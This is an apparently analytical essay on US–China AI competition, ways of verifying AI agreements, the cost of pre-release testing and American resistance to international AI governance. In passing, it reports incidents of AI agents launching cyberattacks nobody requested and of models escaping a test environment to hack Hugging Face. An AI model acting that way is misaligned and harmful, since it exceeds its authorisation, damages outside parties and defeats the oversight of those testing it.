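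Their model has a single round, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead has teams take many steps towards the goal, which lets them match each other's behaviour. Taking precautions uses resources and slows a team down, while skipping them risks a setback that becomes more likely the more often a team does it. The outcome depends on the length of the race as well as the size of the prize. Teams that ignore safety win out when the goal is near, but when it is far away, teams that stay safe as long as their rivals do can keep each other safe, even if monitoring is hard.

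*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover unsafe work. A team that gets caught loses its income for that round because customers reject its product. If two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, an unsafe team that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one takes 60% of the income, instead of the 50% it would get by working safely. If we ignore the cost of safety and the final prize, a one-in-six chance of getting caught cancels this gain, because 60% × 5/6 = 50%. This is more encouraging for companies than for states, since customers can't punish a secret military project.

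*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two models from 2026 that bring the theory closer to today's industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. This resembles the change from 4 to 2 in the two-state game.

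Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict the 2016 result that information is dangerous. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms act over time and can respond if they see each other speed up, whereas teams in a single round can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. This suggests that countries in a real agreement should reveal whether they are keeping the rules, but be more careful about revealing exactly how capable their models are.

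*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a game, choosing between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to governments, but its direction gives some reason to doubt that the country in second place will be the first to slow down.

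### The exchange over Amodei's essay

In both the game and the race models, a lot depends on how much the two sides distrust each other. An exchange in September 2026 gives some idea of that distrust. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI. He pointed to recursive self-improvement and to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon made similar calls.

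He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

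Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But he also wanted the United States to keep its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and he argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thought democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects allowed.

Trump dismissed the calls for his administration to slow AI down, saying on 13 September that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same day, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, as The Straits Times reported in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

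The Chinese foreign ministry was milder. Asked about the essay on 14 September, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Asked the next day about the American calls to slow down, he said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and that no country or company could solve the problem alone. People's Daily's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reported that he supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance. He neither rejected slowing down nor offered to do it in these answers.

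The view of China's commerce ministry is less clear. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry had called the essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony", but the Associated Press linked the ministry's comments at the time to a separate dispute about Chinese companies copying American models. The foreign ministry's answers are better evidence of the government's view of the essay.

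Chinese commentators objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and hold it back at the same time. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst, called the proposal hostile and groundless. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and People's Daily ran the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

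This objection has some force in the two-state game, where joint restraint has so far been worth 3 to each country. If democracies slow down only by as much as their lead, and work to keep that lead, China could keep every promise and still remain in second place. Suppose joint restraint is then worth only 1.5 to China. Pushing ahead while the United States restrains gives China 2, even with the danger included, so China always does better by pushing ahead, and a joint slowdown that locks in an American lead won't attract it.

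The essay was one executive's opinion and the Global Times is a newspaper, so neither shows what the two governments would accept in private. The governments have since opened a dialogue on AI. But the exchange shows how easily a safety proposal can increase distrust. Many Chinese readers took a warning about AI as a plan against China, and an American official who read the Global Times would have found little reason to expect Chinese restraint.

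### What inspectors could check

Verification would help most if countries could check promises without having to trust each other. Tracking chips might make this possible, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to its owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, which are easier to replace. Smuggled chips and undeclared stockpiles would still be a problem.

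Data centres are easier to find than most secret projects. The largest draw as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also use records from companies that supply specialised equipment, and install cameras inside data centres to catch anyone tampering with or moving chips. It also suggests a method used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their declared designs. Data centre inspectors could do the same to look for hidden rooms containing undeclared chips.

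Inspectors would have to check how the chips are being used as well as find them, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data for weeks, so a device that measures the traffic between them could help show what they are doing. Inspectors could also check whether the owner's explanation makes sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

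Developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which makes a hidden training run harder to find by looking for large buildings. They also increasingly improve models by letting them attempt problems and learn from the results. Much of that work looks like ordinary use of a model, so measuring traffic may not be enough to tell training from ordinary use. Whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip would still work in these cases because they don't depend on the size of the site.

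Test results are also hard to verify, because a developer could test a cautious version of its model and release another, or secretly change the model after the test. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints, short codes computed from the model's file that change if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints would show that the company had released the model it tested, but not that the tests were any good or that the company wasn't keeping a stronger model for its own use.

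Ideas are probably the hardest thing to check. A researcher can describe a better training method in a few pages and test it on a small number of chips. If the method makes training much more efficient, a country could build a powerful model with fewer chips than an agreement's threshold for inspection. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would subject more and more ordinary computers to inspection.

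*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) covers both checks that need the other country's permission and checks that don't. The United States can study satellite images of Chinese data centres without permission, and each country's spies can look for large projects in the other. These methods could expose a huge new data centre, but inspectors need access to learn much about the model running inside it.

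*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to chips, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to get past every layer. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, all six would miss only one in 64. But a government that controls who enters its data centres, which devices it installs and what happens to whistleblowers could weaken several layers at once.

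Much of the technology for checking promises doesn't exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, because inspectors with good access to data centres can often do without the missing technology. For example, they can count chips in person instead of relying on a device that reports each chip's location. With enough political will, countries could therefore start checking some promises soon, but they would have to allow inspectors access, which is what they are least willing to give.

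### Why inspection may expose secrets

A nuclear inspector can measure how much uranium a country has without removing any of it. Inspecting AI is riskier because the most valuable part of a frontier model is a file containing its weights, the numbers set during training. A company may spend billions of dollars producing these weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. An inspector might also learn how the company trained the model or see what its customers are doing. The risks would be greater still in a data centre that also does military work.

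The two countries already accuse each other over much smaller leaks. In September 2026, American security agencies said that Chinese developers had made aggressive efforts to "distil" American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so it requires no access to the weights. American officials had earlier accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using this method to build its Kimi K3 model. The Chinese commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also called the practice common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. American companies that worry about what China can learn from their models' answers will worry far more about letting Chinese inspectors into their buildings.

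China would also worry that inspections could reveal how many advanced chips it has and where they came from, which would help the United States enforce its limits on chip sales. Saboteurs could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might try to disrupt the American AI effort if they thought it was close to a decisive advantage. American leaders could be tempted to do the same to China.

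Engineers might be able to reduce these risks with a device that checks whether a data centre is following the rules and reports only "yes" or "no", so that no inspector sees the weights. But the host country would want to be sure that the device didn't secretly send out anything else, and the other country would want to be sure that the host hadn't tampered with it. The two countries could design and build it together, which would take time and a lot of cooperation between governments that currently distrust each other.

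*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race is likely to encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy then makes each country more suspicious of what the other is hiding. Amodei has proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic has committed to doing so. This could help a little, since evaluators would learn to work with sensitive information without leaking it. But the evaluators he suggested, such as METR, are American, and their findings may not convince the Chinese government.

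### How well rivalry explains staying out

These arguments are about keeping promises to restrain AI, but a non-binding call requires much less. A state can sign one without letting in inspectors, and then continue as before. It might even gain by doing so, because in both versions of the game a country that pushes ahead does better if its rival restrains (a payoff of 4 or 2, rather than 1). It should therefore want to sign any statement that makes its rival more likely to slow down. On this logic, the United States and China would both sign every joint call and then ignore it.

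Joint calls for oversight don't bind the countries that sign them, so signing must have some other drawback. For an American president, the most likely one is domestic pressure for a testing law, which could slow American companies whatever China did. Rivalry can then explain staying out, but only together with domestic politics. This seriously weakens the simpler argument that each country refuses to sign because it is waiting for the other.

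The record doesn't fit the simple version very well either. The two countries already saw each other as rivals in 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed outside evaluation of frontier models, but China did not. The two countries made the same choice in nine of the thirteen decisions since 2023, not counting the European convention that China couldn't sign. Each joined or accepted eight of the thirteen, so they would have matched about seven times if their choices were unrelated. Nine is only slightly more, so it is weak evidence that they were waiting for each other.

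Another objection is that a leading country can take some precautions without losing its lead. The 2016 race model supports this, since the leader takes more care as its advantage grows. Amodei also accepted it when he argued that democracies could slow down by as much as their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for China or for an agreement. The decision shows that someone who takes Chinese competition very seriously can still consider a short delay worthwhile, though it does not show what a whole country would do, and Anthropic's American competitors could keep going.

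How much time the United States would lose to testing depends on whether companies can keep developing new models during the tests. Suppose that every new model spends four weeks with outside evaluators. If the company can work on its next model during those weeks, each release comes four weeks later, but the delay doesn't grow. If the company has to stop until the tests are over, and it makes three models a year, it loses twelve weeks every year. Most proposals for testing before release are closer to the first case. Trump's claim that the United States is well ahead therefore makes it harder for him to argue that ordinary testing would let China win.

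The same argument applies much less to China, because a follower has no lead to give up. Participants who fell behind in the 2026 experiment also took more risks. A delay to American companies would reduce their lead, but the Chinese government could reasonably worry that a delay to its own companies would put them further behind. Outside tests would delay both countries' companies if both accepted them, though, so this worry is a reason to ask for equal treatment rather than to refuse testing altogether.

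Some critics doubt that the two countries are in the same race. American companies are mostly trying to build the most capable models, while China is trying to get cheaper, open models widely used around the world. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories and hospitals. He also argues that a better model doesn't create military power by itself, because a country still has to build hardware such as drones. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese companies were adapting to their shortage of chips, and warned against judging the competition by chips alone.

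The length of the supposed race is also open to doubt. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the idea that everything that decides the race must happen within about two years. Amodei had earlier expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's later paper moved the decisive date to 2028. The length matters because *To regulate or not* finds that ignoring safety wins in a short race, while in a long one each side has time to reward the other's restraint and respond to cheating.

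These criticisms weaken the case for racing more than they weaken rivalry as an explanation, because a government can act on a mistaken belief. If Trump thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything, he has a reason to avoid limits on American companies even if the critics are right. Rivalry therefore probably explains a good part of American resistance to regulation, and some of the resistance to calls that might lead to it.

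The fear that oversight would let a rival win explains less about China. In his answers about Amodei's essay, Guo complained about confrontation but never said that oversight would let the United States win. Chinese experts complained about containment. These complaints fit a government that distrusts the people proposing the rules. Such a government might accept similar rules from someone else.

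## Who would bear the costs of oversight

Oversight also has an economic cost, which would fall on very few countries. If frontier models had to pass outside tests before release, the companies that build them would pay for the tests and lose sales while they waited. Nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese, but safer models would benefit people everywhere. A government that hosts frontier companies therefore has less reason to ask for testing than one that doesn't, even if both are equally worried about AI.

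### Where the industry is

By most measures, the AI industry is largely American. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

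Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the website *US vs China*. These figures exclude government money, which plays a bigger part in China, so the real gap is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The annual revenue of Mistral, the best-known European developer, was still below $1 billion in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Most governments that signed the September Call were therefore asking for tests that hardly any of their own companies would have to take.

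### The price of a two-month wait

If a new model would raise the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year by 10%, a two-month wait would cost the company about $0.83 billion ($5 billion × 2/12). The 10% is an assumption, and real models may add much more or less. Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* cites Bloomberg's summer 2026 reports of yearly revenue rates on either side of $50 billion, with OpenAI at $40 billion and Anthropic at $65 billion.

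The company's owners would lose less than the $0.83 billion in revenue, because the company would also avoid the cost of running the model. If that cost is 40 cents of every dollar of revenue (another assumption), the owners would lose about $0.5 billion. Customers, many of them outside the United States, would lose two months' use of the better model. But the company could lose far more than $0.83 billion if a rival that doesn't have to wait takes its customers permanently. This gives a company a strong reason to prefer rules that also bind its competitors.

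Published estimates of testing costs are much lower, though they measure different things. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its planned AI rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it, or 5% to 9% in total. The same share of a $1 billion training cost would be $50 million to $90 million, although frontier tests have little in common with checks on products such as recruitment software. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. By either estimate, most of the cost comes from the delay, which a government could reduce by testing faster or letting evaluators start before the model is finished.

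Now suppose the tests cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.2 percentage points, which saves the world $2 billion on average. If the damage would fall on countries in proportion to their economies, about a quarter of the saving goes to the United States. To keep the example simple, suppose the United States bears the whole cost of the delay.

| | Cost of the delay | Value of the added safety | Net result |
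|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.83 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.33 billion |
| All other countries | 0 | $1.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| World | $0.83 billion | $2 billion | +$1.17 billion |

The tests' benefits exceed their costs for the world but not for the United States. The United States gains on net only if the tests cut the risk by more than about 0.33 percentage points, while the world gains if they cut it by more than 0.08. Norway has less than half of 1% of the world economy, so its share of the added safety is worth about $9 million. Because Norway pays nothing for the tests, it gains from any test that works.

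How much the uneven distribution of costs matters depends on the size of the accident. If an accident could cause a loss of $10 trillion, the United States would gain from tests that cut the risk by as little as one in 3,000. The $0.83 billion cost of testing is only about 0.3% of private investment in American AI in 2025, and a president who took catastrophic risk seriously would be unlikely to refuse testing to save that much. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". A leader who thinks testing prevents nothing will refuse it even if it is cheap. The uneven distribution of costs matters most to leaders who think the risk is real but small.

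If China's six leading AI companies earn a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, the same delay would cost them about a tenth as much. China has about a sixth of the world economy, so it would receive around two thirds as much of the added safety as the United States. On costs alone, China should favor testing more than the United States does.

### How the companies divide

The companies that would pay for oversight disagree about it. On 23 September 2026, two days after the September Call launched, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules.

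Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He also wanted common testing standards (ABC News, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*). Sam Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, went further and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

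The two companies had given up little so far by making these requests. Both had released new models since calling for a slower pace earlier that month, ABC News noted. Amodei's June proposal was more demanding. It called for mandatory third-party tests and government power to block a dangerous model, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The United States could adopt that proposal without waiting for other countries, so it is better evidence that Anthropic would accept oversight that burdens the company, though it would also slow Anthropic's American competitors.

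Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed that companies needed to slow down together. He argued that companies already have "a strong natural incentive" to make their models behave, because people won't want to use AI agents that don't do what they ask. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought companies should pause if they found a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

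Zuckerberg's argument works when the harm falls on the customer, but much less well when it falls on someone else. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face hadn't bought the models, and OpenAI was still testing them, so no customer could have punished OpenAI by shopping elsewhere. The usual economic case for regulation is damage to outsiders, which market pressure doesn't address.

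All these positions also benefit the people who hold them, though that doesn't make them wrong. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead and might like rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

### Whether strict rules favour the richest companies

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI take that last suspicion seriously. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily comply with the rules they are asking for. If a full set of outside tests cost $20 million, for example, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.04% of it on testing one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%.

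A rule that requires developers to be able to shut a model down would be easy for OpenAI to follow and close to impossible for a developer of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw it after a bad test result or an accident, but a company that has published the weights can't get the copies back.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the bigger danger was control by a few companies and countries. When OpenAI's models attacked his company, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but those models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. This is a good argument against safeguards that can't distinguish defenders from attackers, but a weaker one against testing before release, which might have caught the problem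 with OpenAI's models.

The usual reply to the charge that oversight favours large companies is that rules can exempt small ones. Amodei's June proposal would cover only models above a set amount of computing power (Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Governments could also pay for the tests, as Britain does through its institute. Delay doesn't favour large companies in the same way. If a new model adds 10% to revenue, a two-month wait costs a company of any size about 1.7% of a year's revenue.

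An exemption for small companies doesn't settle the dispute over open models, because some of them are very capable. In cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model is only six to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If regulators keep the threshold for testing fixed, open models will cross it about half a year after closed ones. If they keep raising it as the best models improve, open models may stay just below it and escape testing, even with all the capabilities that worried regulators a year earlier. The charge of favouritism is therefore fair against some versions of the rules, and strongest against those that require a developer to keep control of its model after release.

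### Bargaining abroad and at home

A president considering a joint call has to think about Congress, donors and voters as well as other governments. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other while each also has to satisfy the people at home who could block the deal. He called all the deals that would get enough support at home a "win-set". Two leaders can agree only on a deal that is in both countries' win-sets.

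Suppose oversight is measured on a scale from 0 (no outside checks) to 10 (international inspectors who can stop a release). If European governments won't accept less than 4 and an American president's supporters won't accept more than 2, no deal is possible. If American opinion shifts so that anything up to 5 would pass, the two sides could agree on something between 4 and 5.

Putnam also argued that people who lose little if talks fail can reject more deals. This applies to American companies, which can already sell almost everywhere without an agreement. He added that leaders have their own preferences and can turn down a deal that would pass at home. A treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, but a joint call needs only the president's consent, so the president's own view matters more for a call.

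Much of the pressure against AI regulation in the United States has come from the industry's political funds. Leading the Future, the largest network of these "super PACs", started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

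Donors got less for their money than they had hoped. More than $20 million went into the contest over Alex Bores's candidacy in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election filings that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election by late October. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how far the public had turned against AI. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost in November.

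Voters were angriest about data centres. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and that in Texas Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new ones. These votes are only indirect evidence of support for testing, because a voter who opposes a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models. In a more relevant Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Neither result means that voters want an international institution, and in exit polls, prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption ranked high among their complaints.

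Congress is less hostile to AI regulation than the president is. In July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Democrats then won both houses in November 2026, which lets them investigate the administration, pass bills and block nominees, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They can't make Trump sign a joint call, and if he vetoed a testing law, overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. If such a law passed, American companies would already have to pay for testing, so a later president would give up much less by signing a joint call for it.

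### China's interest in open models

Chinese leaders have an industry to support even though they don't face competitive elections, and that industry makes money differently. According to LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China’s AI models really make money*, Chinese developers give away their models or sell access cheaply, then earn money from cloud platforms, project contracts and computing. A free model attracts users around the world, some of whom later pay for these services.

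By one measure the strategy is working. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to figures cited by Evli. Developers who use OpenRouter are probably more willing than most customers to switch to a cheap model, so the figure overstates China's share of the whole market. Foreign sales also matter to Chinese app makers. ForkLog reported that 19 of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI apps earned most of their revenue abroad.

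China's diplomacy fits this interest. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models and said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation China set up in Shanghai in July, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A rule that made it harder to publish open models would therefore burden China more than a two-month wait. The September Call contains no such rule, but Chinese officials could reasonably expect American companies with closed models to influence the safety protocols and standards it asks for. No Chinese official has given this as the reason for staying out, so this explanation is an inference from China's interests.

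### Why company interest can't explain the American position

The American government does not seem to be simply protecting its leading AI companies, since it did not welcome the requests that Amodei and Altman made in New York. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure".

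The government could still be serving other parts of the industry, since its position is close to that of Huang, Zuckerberg and the donors to Leading the Future. OpenAI has been on both sides, with its chief executive asking the UN for shared rules while its president paid for a campaign for light regulation. A president could therefore find industry allies for almost any AI policy, so company interest does not explain why Trump chose this one.

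The distribution of costs has also changed much less than American policy. American companies already dominated frontier AI when the United States endorsed outside evaluation in Seoul in 2024, and the country still stood to bear most of the costs when the next administration reversed that position. Six days after the November 2026 election, the United States stayed out of the Paris Call, although some of its leading AI companies signed it. That is too soon to judge what a new Congress might do, but it fits Putnam's point that a leader can refuse a deal that has plenty of support at home.

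The administration has also been willing to act against an American company. Roytburg reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. These actions show that sparing American companies delay is not the administration's top priority. Trump has boasted of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and on 24 September he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. He was rejecting control by foreign governments and international bodies, but he was keeping a great deal of control for his own government.

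## Disagreement over who should have authority over AI

Trump wants the US Justice Department to police AI and rejects any international body for that job. The Chinese government has supported creating one since 2023. Neither country signed the September Call, which asked UN members to explore a new institution, so the two governments can't share an objection to at least that request. American officials object to any international authority over AI, while Chinese officials accept it in principle but complain about who writes the rules and who gets the technology.

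### How the American position hardened

Under President Biden, the United States drafted a UN resolution on safe AI and endorsed outside evaluation of frontier models in Seoul. The policy changed within weeks of Trump's return to office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that governments were too preoccupied with safety and that "excessive regulation" would waste AI's opportunities. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, identified four arguments in the speech that he meant to appeal to other countries as well. Vance suggested that big companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors, and that regulators could turn AI into a tool of censorship. He also wanted AI to help workers rather than replace them, and said it would need a lot of energy.

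He objected mainly to regulation, foreign as well as American. Seven months later, the administration was objecting to international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, as Axios (2025) reported. He said the UN was the wrong place to manage the technology and that countries should keep control of their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The Stimson Center, a think tank that followed the debate, noted that the tone differed from earlier American statements. In a written statement on military AI, the US government also told the UN that trying to control AI through global bodies was "counterproductive".

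Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing also that AI governance "must be local" because people in different places have different needs (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He spoke before the summit's leaders published their declaration, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States then signed the declaration. American officials "totally" reject global governance, so they evidently don't count a voluntary statement as a form of it.

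Trump made the case himself at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day after Norway and Finland launched their Call. According to Kovac (2026) in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The exact wording is slightly uncertain because Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official transcript, and at least one outlet heard "global scheme".

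In the same speech, Trump announced that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" (SI), because "artificial" made it sound fake. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but Trump applied the term to all AI, so American officials who mention SI may mean an ordinary chatbot.

### Four American arguments and the replies to them

Trump first argues that American law is enough. He told the General Assembly that the Justice Department had already acted on AI "very powerfully", and that it and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in" if necessary, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In Kratsios's more detailed version, each sector's regulators would update their existing rules. For example, the agency that approves medical devices would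 handle medical AI, and bank regulators would handle AI that decides on loans. These agencies know their industries and can already take companies to court.

But a frontier model does not belong to any single sector before its release, and prosecutors usually act after someone has broken a law. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government see some frontier models up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order rules out any licensing requirement and never directly mentions testing. Separately, a federal centre has voluntary evaluation agreements with five big developers. American law therefore gives the government little power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model untested.

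The Justice Department has even less power over a model that a Chinese company builds in China. Someone who thinks Chinese developers are reckless should especially want an outside check on them, which U.S. law can't provide. The argument for relying on domestic law is strongest for harms that begin and end in the United States, such as fraud by an American company against American customers.

Trump's second argument is that international control would slow growth. The UN does work slowly. Its members agreed in September 2024 to hold a global dialogue on AI governance, and the first full session took place 22 months later, in July 2026. The UN's scientific panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grew between 9 and 45 times over those 22 months. Requiring such a slow institution to approve every model would severely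 damage the industry.

However, a slow institution delays companies only if it can stop them. The September Call's signatories suggested one that would set standards, enable verification and call meetings, which are much weaker powers than approving releases. Shared standards can also save companies money. To use illustrative figures, if twenty countries each required their own $20 million set of tests, testing a model for release in all of them would cost $400 million. If they accepted each other's results, it would cost $20 million. An American company that sells worldwide could therefore grow faster under common rules than under the differing national rules that local governance tends to produce.

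The censorship argument comes mainly from Vance. He said AI should be "free from ideological bias" and complained about foreign governments that put pressure on American technology companies. Tasioulas and colleagues think he probably meant the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which both cover online content. They reply that countries with different histories can reasonably have different rules on speech, and that a government that puts America first should let other governments put their own countries first.

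Their reply defends each country's right to make its own rules, so it doesn't help much with a shared international standard. Chinese rules already require chatbots to follow "core socialist values", and China would have a say in any UN body that decided what counts as a safe answer. A better reply is to limit what the body can test. Inspectors could check whether a model helps people make biological weapons or escapes from its test environment without examining what it says about elections. None of the September Call's three requests concerns political speech. The worry would become serious if negotiators later expanded the definition of "safety" to cover misinformation or offensive content. An American government could make a narrow definition a condition of joining.

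Finally, Trump objects to international bodies in general. Griffing (2026) quotes his long attack on them in *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech*. He boasted of stopping the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, from creating a global carbon tax, and he called on countries to leave the International Criminal Court. "There is no global government," he said. At the end of the attack, he treated AI as another case of the same problem.

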